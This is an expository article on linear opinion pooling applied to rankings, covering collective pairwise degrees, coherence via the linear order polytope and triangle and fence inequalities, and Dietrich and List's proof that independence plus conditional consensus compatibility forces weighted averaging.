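# Linear pooling of individual rankings into collective pairwise degrees of belief

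## What is pooled, and what does a collective degree of belief mean?

Linear pooling combines several people's opinions into one group opinion by taking a weighted average. Statisticians, economists and philosophers have mostly studied it for the probabilities of ordinary events. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, begin with three epidemiologists who are 20, 60 and 70 per cent sure that polio will be gone by 2030. With equal weights, linear pooling gives the group a probability of 50 per cent. A policymaker may want such a figure as a summary, or the group may need one to act on as a single body, as a company's board does.

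The same method works for comparisons. When people rank the same things in different orders, they disagree about which thing comes higher in at least one pair. A weighted average of their judgments gives every pair a number between 0 and 1.

### From rankings to collective degrees

Alternatives are the things people compare, such as candidates, policies, grant applications or holiday destinations. A ranking orders them from best to worst without ties. It is complete, meaning that it orders every pair of alternatives, and transitive, meaning that if it puts a above b and b above c, it also puts a above c. A profile is a list of rankings, one for each individual. Each individual also has a non-negative weight, and the weights sum to 1. The arithmetic is the same whether a weight stands for expertise, a shareholding or the size of a bloc whose members all vote alike.

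To average rankings, one first has to write them as numbers. Someone who ranks a above b holds, in effect, an extreme opinion: the proposition "a ranks above b" gets 1 and the proposition "b ranks above a" gets 0. The group's number for the first proposition, written P(a over b), is then the average of these ones and zeros, each multiplied by its owner's weight. Since the zeros contribute nothing, the formula for any two alternatives x and y comes down to

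P(x over y) = the sum of the weights of all individuals who rank x above y.

This number is the collective pairwise degree for x over y. For example, suppose three individuals rank the alternatives a, b and c. The first has weight 0.40 and ranks them a, b, c; the second has weight 0.35 and ranks them b, c, a; the third has weight 0.25 and ranks them c, a, b.

| Ranking | Weight | a over b | b over c | c over a |
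|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0.40 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| b, c, a | 0.35 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| c, a, b | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Collective degree | | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The first and third individuals put a above b, so P(a over b) is 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65. Similarly, P(b over c) is 0.40 + 0.35 = 0.75, and P(c over a) is 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60. The opposite comparisons get the remainders, which are 0.35 for b over a, 0.25 for c over b and 0.40 for a over c. All three degrees in the bottom row exceed one half, but no ranking could contain all three comparisons, which is a problem for anyone who wants yes-or-no answers from the table.

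Nothing in the averaging depends on the individual numbers being 0 or 1. If individual i gives the comparison a degree Pᵢ(x over y) anywhere between 0 and 1, and has weight wᵢ, the general formula is

P(x over y) = w₁P₁(x over y) + w₂P₂(x over y) + … + wₙPₙ(x over y).

Suppose the first individual has doubts, and is 70 per cent confident in the ranking a, b, c and 30 per cent confident in b, a, c. That person's degree for a over b is now 0.7. The degrees for the other two comparisons stay at 1 and 0, because c comes last in both rankings. The group's degree for a over b becomes 0.40 × 0.7 + 0.35 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.53, and the rest of the bottom row does not move. (An individual's degrees do have to be coherent, meaning that some probability distribution over complete rankings yields them, as the 70–30 split does here.)

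Suppose we replace the doubtful individual with a bloc of the same total weight whose members have no doubts, seven tenths of it ranking a, b, c and three tenths b, a, c. The bottom row stays the same. A collective degree therefore combines individuals' own doubt with disagreement between them, and nobody who sees only the total can tell how much each contributed.

### The propositions and two conditions

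Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one*, brought pairwise comparisons into the theory of pooling. They define an agenda as the set of propositions to which the group wants to assign probabilities. The preference agenda consists of every proposition of the form "x ranks above y" for two distinct alternatives. With three alternatives it has six propositions, which form three opposite pairs. With 18 alternatives it has 306 propositions, or 153 pairs.

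The preference agenda leaves out compound propositions such as "a ranks above b, or c ranks above b". Earlier theorems on linear pooling assumed that an agenda contained all such compounds. Dietrich and List dropped this assumption, arguing that real committees seldom need a probability for a compound such as "a blizzard or an interest-rate increase" and may be unable to give one even when they have a view on each event.

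Much of the argument for and against linear pooling concerns two conditions. One is independence, which means that the collective degree for a pair depends only on the individual degrees for that pair. For example, if the third individual in the table moves c to the bottom, their ranking changes from c, a, b to a, b, c. P(c over a) then falls from 0.60 to 0.35 and P(b over c) rises from 0.75 to 1, but P(a over b) stays at 0.65 because nobody has changed their mind about a and b.

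The other condition, consensus preservation, means that if every individual is certain of a comparison, the group is certain of it too. For example, after the same change of mind, all three individuals put b above c, so the collective degree for b over c is 1. The condition applies only to certainty. If everyone gave b over c a degree of 0.8, linear pooling would return 0.8, but consensus preservation alone would not require it to.

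### Where the method comes from

Dietrich and List trace linear pooling to the statistician Mervyn Stone in 1961 "or even Laplace". Pierre-Simon Laplace was already dealing with rankings. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), he imagined giving each member of an assembly an urn full of balls. Each member spreads the balls over several rival propositions according to the probability he attaches to each, and the assembly adds up the balls. Apart from a division by the number of members, this is linear pooling with equal weights.

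Laplace saw, however, that a ballot shows only the order in which a voter ranks the propositions, not the number of balls the voter would give each one. He therefore averaged over all distributions of the balls consistent with that order. For three propositions, this gives the first choice 11/18 of the balls, the second 5/18 and the third 2/18. Laplace thus treated a ranking as evidence of an unstated graded opinion, whereas the formula above converts it directly into certainty about every pair. Which treatment is right depends on how sure voters are about each pair, and a voter who is sure of their first choice may well be guessing about the order of the lower ones.

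Laplace also distinguished propositions from candidates and gave them different scoring rules. If one of several contrary propositions is true, the others are false, but several rival candidates can all have merit. A related question for every collective degree of belief is whether there is anything for the rankings to be right or wrong about.

### Three readings of the number

On the belief reading, P(a over b) = 0.65 means that the group is 65 per cent confident that a ranks above b in the correct ranking. Dietrich and List argue that this reading makes sense only if there is a fact of the matter about which ranking is correct, such as an objective order of quality. The underlying idea is much older. Young (1988) recounts in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* that the Marquis de Condorcet treated voting as a search for the best decision by people who sometimes make mistakes.

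*A Unified Statistical Learning Model for Rankings and Scores* (Pearce and Erosheva, 2022) analyses a grant review panel that the American Institute of Biological Sciences ran in the autumn of 2020. Nine judges discussed 18 proposals and scored them openly, and then each was asked to rank their best six in private. Pearce and Erosheva assume that every proposal has a true underlying quality, that these qualities imply a true order, and that the judges differ by chance and not because of "true ideological differences". Under those assumptions, a collective degree of belief that one proposal is better than another is a belief about their true order.

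Seven of the judges handed in rankings, and five of them put the same proposal first. With equal weights, the collective degree for that proposal over any other is therefore at least 5/7, or about 0.71. This degree is a compromise that averages seven opinions, each recorded as complete certainty. It is not the probability that the proposal is better given the votes. Suppose that each judge gets a comparison right seven times in ten, independently of the others, and that the two proposals looked equally good before the vote. After a split of five to two, the probability that the favoured proposal is better is about 0.93. Dietrich and List (2014), in their survey *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, defend linear pooling as a fair representation of individual opinions but not as a good way of tracking the truth.

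The recorded certainty is doubtful. Pearce and Erosheva compared each judge's ranking with the order implied by the same judge's scores, and found that the two disagreed on between 2 and 22 pairs of proposals for each judge. Some of these disagreements may reflect second thoughts after the discussion, but a judge who reverses 22 comparisons in one meeting was probably not certain of all of them, and a degree between 0 and 1 would describe that judge better. The formula for complete rankings also cannot fill in the whole table when a judge lists only the best six of 18 proposals, because such a list leaves the other twelve unordered among themselves and so settles only 87 of the 153 pairs.

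One can also doubt that research proposals have a true order. *Peer-review under review* (2018), a statistical study of how referees rank proposals at the European Southern Observatory, adopts what it calls the True Grade Hypothesis, that every proposal has a true grade and that the average grade from a very large number of referees would reveal it. The study concedes that the existence of true grades is "obviously debatable", since nobody can judge a proposal outside its context. If a true grade is only the average over a very large number of referees, then "a is better than b" is a claim about referees, and a panel's degree of belief is a forecast of what a far bigger panel would decide. In resampled panels of three, 43 per cent of the proposals that one panel placed in its top quarter also reached the top quarter of another, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance. This is some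 evidence that the referees were responding to the same thing, though shared taste would explain the agreement as well as real quality would.

Now suppose the three individuals are friends planning a holiday, and the alternatives are the coast (a), the mountains (b) and a city (c). A friend who ranks the mountains first is not mistaken, because there is no correct ranking. The group therefore has no correct ranking to be 65 per cent confident in, and the belief reading fails. The belief reading can apply again if the friends instead ask which trip would make them happiest as a group. But then they have to rank the trips by their predictions, and a friend who prefers the mountains might have to put the coast first.

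For such cases, Dietrich and List offer a reading in terms of vague preference. P(x over y) is then the degree to which someone prefers x to y, and there need not be a fact of the matter. They still require the degrees to be coherent in the same sense as before, which is a stronger requirement than in the usual theories of fuzzy preference. This reading fits a friend who leans towards the coast but is also drawn to the mountains, and whose preference is better described by 0.7 than by 1. It fits the group less well, because every individual in the table has a firm preference and the collective degree is still 0.65. Saying that the group prefers the coast to degree 0.65 treats three decided people as one person who is torn, which needs some defence. On the grant panel, the reading fails even for the individual judges. A judge who hesitates between two applications is unsure which is better,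 and how much he or she would like either of them to win is irrelevant.

The most modest reading treats the number as a share of support. *Randomized collective choices based on a fractional tournament* (Sprumont, 2025) uses tables that record, for every pair of alternatives, the proportion of voters who prefer one to the other. When individuals have unequal weights, the number is a share of the total weight rather than of the voters. This reading works for both groups because it requires only the ballots. In the first group, 65 per cent of the weight favours the coast over the mountains. In the second, at least five of the seven judges who ranked put the favoured proposal above any given rival. The reading also suits elections in which people vote in secret on one pair at a time and nobody sees a full ranking.

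The share reading interprets a collective degree of belief as a share of support, which has no direct bearing on what the group should think. A funding agency wants to know which application is better, and it can infer that from a share of support only with a further premise about how reliable the judges are. The share reading also becomes strained when individuals submit degrees between 0 and 1, because it must then assume that a person can split their support for a single comparison.

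The formula gives the same number on every reading, but the reading affects which weights are appropriate. An agency that treats the degrees as beliefs about quality has reason to give more weight to judges with a good record. Friends who treat them as shares of support will probably want to count equally, even if one of them knows more about mountains.

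## Which sets of pairwise degrees can come from pooled rankings?

Suppose a committee publishes a table in which P(a over b), P(b over c) and P(c over a) are all 0.75, and each opposite comparison gets the remaining 0.25. No group of people with rankings could have produced this table, whatever their number or weights. *Introductory notes on stochastic rationality* (Border, 2007) gives a short proof. Anyone who ranks c above a must also rank b above a, c above b, or both. The weight behind "c over a" therefore cannot exceed the combined weight behind "b over a" and "c over b". In the committee's table, the weight behind "c over a" is 0.75, but the other two weights add up to only 0.5.

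### Coherence

For a whole table to be coherent, there must be a single probability distribution over complete rankings such that, for every pair, P(x over y) equals the total probability of the rankings that place x above y. Dietrich and List require, for any agenda, that the degrees can be extended to a full probability function that also covers the compound propositions. On the preference agenda the two requirements are equivalent, because the possible states of affairs are the rankings.

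Linear pooling always preserves coherence. Let πᵢ(r) be the probability that individual i gives to the ranking r. Now mix these distributions, using the individuals' weights:

π(r) = w₁π₁(r) + w₂π₂(r) + … + wₙπₙ(r).

The new numbers are non-negative and sum to 1, so π is also a distribution over rankings. Summing π(r) over all rankings that place x above y gives w₁P₁(x over y) + … + wₙPₙ(x over y), which is the pooled degree. When everyone submits a single ranking, π gives each ranking the total weight of the people who hold it. In the running example, these weights are 0.40 for a, b, c; 0.35 for b, c, a; and 0.25 for c, a, b.

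Conversely, every coherent table comes from some probability distribution over rankings. If each ranking is assigned to a bloc of voters whose weight equals that ranking's probability, pooling the blocs returns the table. So if the weights can be chosen freely, pooled rankings can produce exactly the coherent tables. Fixed weights allow far fewer tables. For example, if three people with weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 each give one ranking, every degree has to be a sum of some of those weights, so a degree of 0.5 is impossible.

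A table can be represented as a point in space. With three alternatives, the numbers P(a over b), P(b over c) and P(c over a) determine the rest of the table, so each table is a point in a cube with sides of length 1. Six of the cube's eight corners are rankings; for example, the ranking a, b, c is the corner (1, 1, 0). The other two corners, (1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0), are the two cycles, which no individual can hold. Pooling takes weighted averages of the six rankings, and the set of all such averages is called the convex hull of the rankings. For any number of alternatives, this convex hull is called the linear order polytope. *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (Davis-Stober, Doignon and colleagues, 2017) defines a table as coherent if and only if it lies in that polytope.

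### The triangle inequalities

To find out whether a point lies in the convex hull, one needs conditions on the degrees themselves. The simplest come from counting. Take the three cyclic comparisons "a over b", "b over c" and "c over a". No ranking can satisfy all three, because they form a cycle. No ranking can violate all three either, because then c would be above b, b above a and a above c, which is the reverse cycle. Every ranking therefore satisfies either one or two of them, and a weighted average of ones and twos lies between 1 and 2:

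1 ≤ P(a over b) + P(b over c) + P(c over a) ≤ 2.

These are the triangle inequalities, which also apply to every three alternatives in a larger table. When there are only three alternatives, they are also sufficient. Each inequality cuts off one of the cube's cyclic corners, and the remaining solid has eight faces and six corners, which are the six rankings. The cuts remove a third of the cube's volume, so a table of three numbers picked at random has a two-thirds chance of being coherent.

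Border shows that a table whose three cyclic degrees all equal α is coherent exactly when α lies between 1/3 and 2/3. Such a table results from assigning probability α − 1/3 to each of the rankings abc, bca and cab, and 2/3 − α to each of the other three.

The running example is exactly at the upper bound (0.65 + 0.75 + 0.60 = 2) because each of its three rankings satisfies two of the cyclic comparisons. A group with these weights cannot have a stronger cycle unless one of its members holds a cycle.

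Other pooling formulas can exceed the bound. Suppose a group wants its degrees to favour the larger side more strongly, so it squares the two shares for each pair and rescales them to sum to 1. The degrees 0.65, 0.75 and 0.60 become about 0.78, 0.90 and 0.69. Their sum is 2.37, so the new table is incoherent even though every individual ranking was coherent. The squaring formula satisfies both independence and consensus preservation, so those two conditions do not guarantee a coherent result.

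### Six alternatives

Dridi (1980), in *Sur les distributions binaires associées à des distributions ordinales*, determined when the triangle inequalities are sufficient for coherence. As Doignon and Rexhep (2015) state the result in *Primary Facets Of Order Polytopes*, the inequalities suffice if and only if there are at most five alternatives, given that every degree is non-negative and opposite degrees sum to 1. Five alternatives form ten triples, each with two inequalities, so twenty triangle inequalities are enough in that case.

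A table with six alternatives, a₁, a₂, a₃, b₁, b₂ and b₃, shows what goes wrong after that. Each b is certainly above each a with a different subscript. Every other pair, including any two a's or any two b's, has degree 1/2. The degrees for each a over each b are as follows.

| | over b₁ | over b₂ | over b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| a₂ | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| a₃ | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

All the triangle inequalities hold, because the sum for each of the twenty triples lies between 1 and 2, inclusive. Three a's, or three b's, give 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.5. A triple such as a₁, a₂, b₃ gives P(a₁ over a₂) + P(a₂ over b₃) + P(b₃ over a₁) = 1/2 + 0 + 1 = 1.5. When two members share a number, the sum equals one of the bounds. For example, a₁, a₂, b₁ gives 1/2 + 0 + 1/2 = 1. Triples with two b's work in the same way, and their largest sum is 2.

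Nevertheless, the table is incoherent. Suppose some ranking with positive probability has a₁ above b₁ and a₂ above b₂. The table makes it certain that b₁ is above a₂ and b₂ is above a₁, so the ranking would have a₁ above b₁, b₁ above a₂, a₂ above b₂ and b₂ above a₁, which is a cycle. The same argument applies to any two of the three indices, so the events "a₁ above b₁", "a₂ above b₂" and "a₃ above b₃" exclude one another. Their probabilities can therefore sum to at most 1, but in the table they sum to 1.5.

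With only two numbers the trouble disappears. The events "a₁ above b₁" and "a₂ above b₂" still exclude each other, but their degrees sum to exactly 1, and an even split between the rankings b₂, a₁, b₁, a₂ and b₁, a₂, b₂, a₁ yields every degree. By Dridi's result, one can in fact delete any single alternative from the table of six and the remaining five will be coherent. An auditor who examined the table five alternatives at a time would never find the fault. (The same configuration later helps to show when pooling has to be linear.)

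The counting argument behind the triangle inequalities extends to cases like this. Border presents a theorem of McFadden and Richter which, applied to pairs, implies that a table is coherent if and only if it passes a test for every list of comparisons, including lists with repetitions. The sum of the degrees on the list must not exceed the largest number of its items that a single ranking can satisfy.

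The table of six has six certain comparisons and three of the form "a₁ over b₁". A ranking that satisfies all six certain comparisons can satisfy at most one of the other three. A ranking that satisfies two of those three violates at least one certain comparison, and one that satisfies all three violates at least three. No ranking can therefore satisfy more than seven of the nine, so pooled degrees for these comparisons can sum to at most seven. Doignon and Rexhep call this condition the 3-fence inequality. The table violates it because its degrees sum to 7.5.

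A complete list of such conditions grows very quickly with the number of alternatives. Doignon and Rexhep record that a complete list without redundancies has 40 inequalities for five alternatives, 910 for six and 87,472 for seven. For eight the count is at least 488,602,996, and no one has compiled a complete list. Of the 910 for six alternatives, 70 are triangle inequalities or require a degree to be non-negative. Relabelling the alternatives in the 3-fence inequality gives another 120, which leaves 720 of other kinds. In *A necessary but insufficient condition for the stochastic binary choice problem*, Gilboa formulated a wider family of conditions that includes the fence inequalities as a special case, then produced a table that meets all of them and is still incoherent.

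Probably nobody will find a short list. Doignon and Rexhep point out that such a list would make it easy to find the ranking that disagrees least with a given collection of opinions. That problem is NP-hard, so a complete list whose length grew only polynomially with the number of alternatives would imply P = NP, which most computer scientists do not believe.

A group that pools actual rankings gets a coherent table automatically. Coherence needs checking only when there is a table but no rankings, for instance when experts state a degree for each pair directly. A computer can then search for a suitable distribution without going through all the inequalities. Davis-Stober and colleagues build each ranking by starting from the empty set and adding one alternative at a time until all are included. A ranking is then a path through a network of sets, and a distribution over rankings is one unit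 of flow divided among the paths. If each path adds the best alternatives first, P(x over y) is the total flow along the steps that add x while y is still missing. For eight alternatives, the computer looks for non-negative flows on 1,024 steps instead of checking the 488 million or more inequalities.

Each added alternative still slightly more than doubles the size of the network. Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026) use it in *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* to test tables of up to 35 alternatives on a desktop computer with 32 GB of graphics memory. On data about pairs, their method is often at least 100 times faster than the best earlier one, which could take more than seven days for 35 alternatives. It could easily test a table for the grant panel's 18 proposals.

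### Different groups, same table

Coherence guarantees that at least one distribution lies behind a table, but there may be many. Sprumont gives the simplest case. Suppose every degree among a, b and c is 1/2. Half the group may rank a, b, c and the other half c, b, a, so that the two halves cancel on every pair. But a group split evenly between a, c, b and b, c, a has the same table. In the first group nobody puts b first, whereas in the second half the people do, and nobody puts c first. Anyone who wants to know which alternative the most people like best cannot always find out from the pairwise degrees. (This becomes a difficulty for anyone who wants to use the table to choose by lottery from three or more alternatives.)

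With three alternatives, Sprumont shows that the distribution is unique exactly when the table lies on the surface of the solid of coherent tables. The running example lies on the surface, so we can recover the distribution from it. Because the cyclic degrees sum to 2, only the three rankings that satisfy two cyclic comparisons can have weight. Of these, only a, b, c violates "c over a", so its weight is 1 − 0.60 = 0.40. In the same way, b, c, a has weight 1 − 0.65 = 0.35, and c, a, b has weight 1 − 0.75 = 0.25.

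A little doubt is enough to destroy this. When the person with weight 0.40 was 70 per cent confident in a, b, c and 30 per cent confident in b, a, c, P(a over b) fell to 0.53 and the sum fell to 1.88. These two distributions now yield the same table:

| Ranking | As submitted | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| b, a, c | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| b, c, a | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| c, a, b | 0.25 | 0.15 |
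| c, b, a | 0 | 0.10 |

In the submitted distribution, rankings that put b first have a total weight of 0.47, and those that put a first have 0.28. In the other distribution, a comes first with a weight of 0.38 and b with 0.37. The problem gets worse with more alternatives, since a table for four alternatives has six free numbers and a distribution over their 24 rankings has 23.

### How much transitivity survives averaging?

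Collective degrees keep a weaker version of the transitivity that every individual ranking has. Since P(c over a) is 1 − P(a over c), the upper triangle inequality is the same as

P(a over c) ≥ P(a over b) + P(b over c) − 1.

A group's doubt about a over c is at most the sum of its doubts about a over b and b over c. If it is 10 per cent short of certainty about a over b and 10 per cent short about b over c, it is at most 20 per cent short about a over c. When both premises are certain, so is the conclusion. But the guarantee weakens quickly, since two degrees of 0.75 ensure only that the conclusion gets at least 0.5, and two degrees just above one half ensure almost nothing. In the running example, the formula gives a lower bound of 0.65 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.40, which equals P(a over c).

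A mixture of rankings can violate a stronger condition that many people expect to hold, which psychologists call weak stochastic transitivity. It requires that if P(a over b) and P(b over c) are both at least one half, then P(a over c) is too. Any single ranking satisfies this condition, but the mixture in the running example does not.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, illustrate the point with a student who repeatedly offers his adviser a choice between two of three meeting places. She prefers the alumni centre to the library, the library to the coffee shop, and the coffee shop to the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time. She teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the nearer place, so her ranking on any given day is transitive, although the student suspects that she is irrational. Her three rankings form the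 same cycle as those in the running example, with equal weights.

The student considers moving to another adviser, whose choices look more sensible. That adviser picks the alumni centre over the library and the library over the coffee shop 90 per cent of the time each, and the alumni centre over the coffee shop 70 per cent of the time. These figures satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, but they are incoherent because the last one would have to be at least 80 per cent. Neither condition implies the other, so a majority cycle in a table is no evidence that anyone behind it has cyclic opinions, and a table without a cycle may still be one that no set of rankings could produce.

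The distinction has changed how some psychologists read their data. In 1969, Amos Tversky had people choose repeatedly between pairs of gambles, and used weak stochastic transitivity to test whether a person's preferences are transitive. Regenwetter and colleagues tested the triangle inequalities instead, on his data and those of more than 20 other studies, and found violations only about as often as chance would produce them. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010), by the same three researchers, also criticizes the older test for treating degrees of 0.51 and 0.99 as the same, a criticism that applies equally to groups.

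### Margins without a fixed number of voters

The limits on coherent tables apply to shares, and they disappear if one considers only differences in vote counts and leaves the number of voters open. The margin of x over y is P(x over y) minus P(y over x), so the triangle inequalities require the three margins around a cycle to sum to between −1 and 1. In the running example, the margins are 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20, which sum to exactly 1. If all voters have equal weight, multiplying a margin by the number of voters gives the votes for x minus the votes for y, which is a whole number.

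According to Sprumont, Debord proved in 1987 that whole-number margins can take any values, provided they are all even or all odd. They must be all even or all odd because the margin of x over y is the number of voters minus twice the number who rank y above x, which is odd exactly when the number of voters is odd. Any table of even margins can be built by adding voters two at a time. One ranks x first, y second and the rest in some order. The other ranks the rest first, in the reverse order, and then x and y. The two agree that x is above y and cancel out on every other pair, so the margin of x over y rises by 2 and no other margin changes. Any table of odd margins can be built by the same steps, starting from a single voter, whose ranking makes every margin 1 or −1.

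The committee's table gives each of the three cyclic comparisons a degree of 0.75. If the committee had four members, each comparison would win by three votes to one, a margin of 2, and no four rankings can produce all three results. Six rankings can produce the same margins. If two voters rank a, b, c, two rank b, c, a and two rank c, a, b, each cyclic comparison wins by four votes to two, so its degree is 2/3 instead of 3/4.

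The same method works for the table of six alternatives. Two voters for each of the six certain comparisons give twelve voters in total. Each b beats every a that has a different number, by seven votes to five, and every other pair is tied. The wins and ties match those in the incoherent table, but the degree for each win is 7/12 instead of 1. A voting rule that depends only on how the margins compare with one another can therefore be given any pattern, however cyclic, even though every voter has a proper ranking.

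## Why take a weighted average?

A group can combine its members' opinions in many ways, so choosing a weighted average needs a stronger reason than ease. The usual argument starts from conditions that a sensible method should meet and proves that only weighted averages meet them. In their survey, Dietrich and List favour this approach because people can judge conditions one at a time more easily than they can judge a complete formula.

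### The classic theorem

János Aczél and Carl Wagner (1980) and Kevin McConway (1981) proved the best-known result of this kind. It concerns a full algebra, which is a set of propositions that also contains every "not", "and" and "or" combination of its members. Suppose a group pools probabilities on a full algebra with more than four propositions. If its method satisfies independence and consensus preservation, the method must be linear pooling, with the same weights for every proposition. (Elkin and Pettigrew state the theorem with a stronger premise, that the group adopts any degree on which all its members agree, but agreement about certainties is enough.)

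For example, suppose there will be heavy rain, light rain or no rain tomorrow. The group's degrees for the three must sum to 1. Under independence, the group has to work out each degree without looking at the other two, so it cannot rescale them afterwards. If everyone gives each possibility 1/3, and the group squares the shares for and against each one as in the previous section, each 1/3 becomes 1/5 and the total is only 3/5. Weighted averages avoid this problem because each individual's degrees sum to 1.

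Independence alone would let the group mix a fixed opinion of its own into its members' views, for instance by giving last year's forecast half the weight. Consensus preservation rules this out, because the group would be unsure of rain even when all its members were certain of it.

The theorem fails when there are only four propositions. For example, the algebra built on "rain" contains "rain", "no rain", a proposition that is always true and one that is always false. The squaring formula works there because its degrees for rain and no rain always sum to 1. Later authors extended the theorem to infinite populations and to probabilities that only rank events by likelihood, according to *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019).

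### Why comparisons need their own theorem

The preference agenda is much smaller than the full algebra. With three alternatives, it has six propositions and the full algebra has 64, one for every set of rankings. With four alternatives, the numbers are 12 and 16,777,216.

If a group asked its members for probabilities on the whole algebra, the classic theorem would apply, but independence would have to hold for propositions such as "the correct ranking is either a, b, c or c, b, a". Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*, object to independence for such compound propositions. One of their examples is the event that an unknown number lies more than 37 away from the nearest prime. It would be artificial to pool opinions about that event while ignoring what people think about the number's size.

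Leaving out the compounds removes these cases, but it also removes a step of the classic proof, which needs at least three propositions of which exactly one must be true. Two comparisons exclude each other only if they are opposites, like "a over b" and "b over a", so the preference agenda never contains three mutually exclusive propositions.

Dietrich and List proved three theorems for agendas that need not be algebras. All three assume independence, but they differ in how much consensus the group has to respect. A stronger consensus condition gives a result for more agendas.

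| If the group satisfies independence and | pooling must be linear on every agenda that is | Preference agenda with three or more alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| consensus compatibility | non-nested, with more than four uncertain propositions | covered |
| conditional consensus compatibility | non-simple | covered |
| consensus preservation | path-connected and partitional | not covered |

An agenda is nested if, apart from negations, its propositions form a line in which each implies the next, such as "more than 10 mm of rain", "more than 5 mm" and "more than 1 mm". An agenda is non-simple if it contains three or more propositions that cannot all be true together, though any smaller selection of them can, such as "a over b", "b over c" and "c over a". An agenda is path-connected if a series of inferences leads from any proposition to any other, where each inference may use other propositions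 in the agenda as premises. For instance, "a over b" leads to "a over c" with the help of "b over c". An agenda is partitional if it contains three or more propositions of which exactly one must be true. The preference agenda is not partitional.

With more than two alternatives, any method of pooling pairwise degrees that satisfies independence and conditional consensus compatibility is linear. Dietrich and List rely on conditional consensus compatibility because they do not know the weakest conditions under which plain consensus preservation is enough, and their theorem for plain consensus preservation does not cover rankings.

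### Certainty about "if … then"

The condition reflects the idea that a group should keep the conditional certainties its members share. If everyone is certain that a civil war would bring a famine, the group should be certain of it too. But degrees of belief in single comparisons often don't determine conditional beliefs. Someone split evenly between the rankings a, b, c and c, b, a, like the group in the previous section, gives 1/2 to every comparison and is certain that if a is above b, then b is above c. Someone split evenly between a, c, b and b, c, a also gives 1/2 to every comparison, but is certain that if a is above b, then c is above b.

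Dietrich and List therefore ask what each individual could be certain of. They consider finite lists of statements of the form "if A, then B", where A and B are comparisons. An individual's degrees are compatible with certainty about a list if some distribution over rankings yields those degrees and gives probability 0 to every ranking in which A is true and B is false for at least one statement on the list. Conditional consensus compatibility means that whenever every individual's degrees are compatible with certainty about a list, the group's degrees are too.

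For example, suppose everyone submits 1/2 for every pair. Each of them could be certain that a is above b if and only if b is above c, which amounts to two "if … then" statements. A group answer of 0.6 for a over b and 0.5 for b over c would violate the condition, because two propositions that are certain to be either both true or both false must have the same probability.

With three alternatives, the condition has a simpler form. Each ranking is the only exception to some "if … then" statement. For instance, "if b is above a, then c is above a" fails only in the ranking b, a, c. Being certain of such a statement rules out that one ranking, and being certain of a list of such statements can rule out any set of rankings. So if every individual's degrees could come from the same set of rankings alone, the group's degrees must be able to as well.

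### The proof

Under independence, each pair has its own formula for turning a list of individual degrees into a collective degree. The first step is to show that all these formulas are the same.

Let x₁, …, xₙ be any degrees, one for each individual. Suppose individual i gives probability xᵢ to the ranking a, b, c and 1 − xᵢ to b, c, a, with any other alternatives below these in a fixed order. Then i's degrees for a over b and for a over c are both xᵢ. Everyone is certain that a is above b exactly when a is above c, so the group must give these comparisons the same degree. Since the xᵢ were arbitrary, the formulas for a over b and a over c are the same. The same argument, with everyone dividing their probability between a, b, c and c, a, b, shows that the formulas for a over c and b over c are the same. So comparisons that share their upper or lower alternative have the same formula, and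 a chain of such comparisons links any two. For example, a over b is linked to b over a through a over c and then b over c. Every comparison therefore has the same formula, D.

The next step uses the three rankings of the running example. Let individual i give probability xᵢ to b, c, a, probability yᵢ to c, a, b and probability zᵢ to a, b, c, where the three sum to 1. Of these rankings, only b, c, a has b above a, only c, a, b has c above b, and only a, b, c has a above c. The individual's degrees for those three comparisons are therefore xᵢ, yᵢ and zᵢ. Everyone's degrees can come from these rankings alone, so the group's can too. The three collective degrees are then the probabilities of three rankings, exactly one of which is correct, and they must sum to 1. Writing x, y and z for the lists of individual degrees, we get

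D(x) + D(y) + D(z) = 1 whenever x + y + z = 1,

where "= 1" after the lists means that the sum is 1 for every individual. By the triangle inequalities, coherence alone would have allowed any sum from 1 to 2.

The rest is algebra. If everyone gives a comparison degree 0, the group does too, so D(0) = 0. Setting z to 0 shows that D(x) + D(1 − x) = 1. For any lists x and y whose sum never exceeds 1, we therefore have both

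D(x) + D(y) + D(1 − x − y) = 1 and D(x + y) + D(1 − x − y) = 1.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives D(x + y) = D(x) + D(y).

Now suppose one individual gives a comparison degree t and everyone else gives it 0, and call the resulting collective degree f(t). Then f(s + t) = f(s) + f(t), which is Cauchy's functional equation. It follows that f(0.1) is a tenth of f(1), that f(0.7) is seven tenths of f(1), and so on for every fraction. Since collective degrees are never negative, f can never decrease as t grows, so irrational values of t cannot depart from the pattern. Hence f(t) = w × t, where w = f(1). Adding up the contributions of all the individuals gives

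D(x₁, …, xₙ) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ.

The weights sum to 1 because the group is certain when everyone is.

The proof also shows that an individual's weight is the collective degree of belief in a comparison when that person alone is certain of it and everyone else is certain of the opposite. In the running example, only the first individual ranks a above c, so P(a over c) equals that person's weight, 0.40. The theorem does not determine the weights, and it even allows one person to have a weight of 1.

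It does exclude weights that vary from pair to pair, which a group might want if its members have different specialities. Suppose the three individuals in the running example agree that the first knows most about a and b, the second about b and c, and the third about c and a. If the group defers to the specialist on each pair, it ends up certain of a cycle, with a above b, b above c and c above a, even though this method satisfies independence and respects every unanimous certainty. In their survey, Dietrich and List call weights that depend on the proposition plausible in principle, but point out that they can break the laws of probability.

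### Two alternatives

This argument fails for two alternatives, because there is no cycle and no chain of comparisons leads from a over b to b over a. Any two numbers between 0 and 1 that sum to 1 are coherent, so many formulas are available. For example, the squaring formula, which turns 0.65 into about 0.78, satisfies both of the theorem's conditions.

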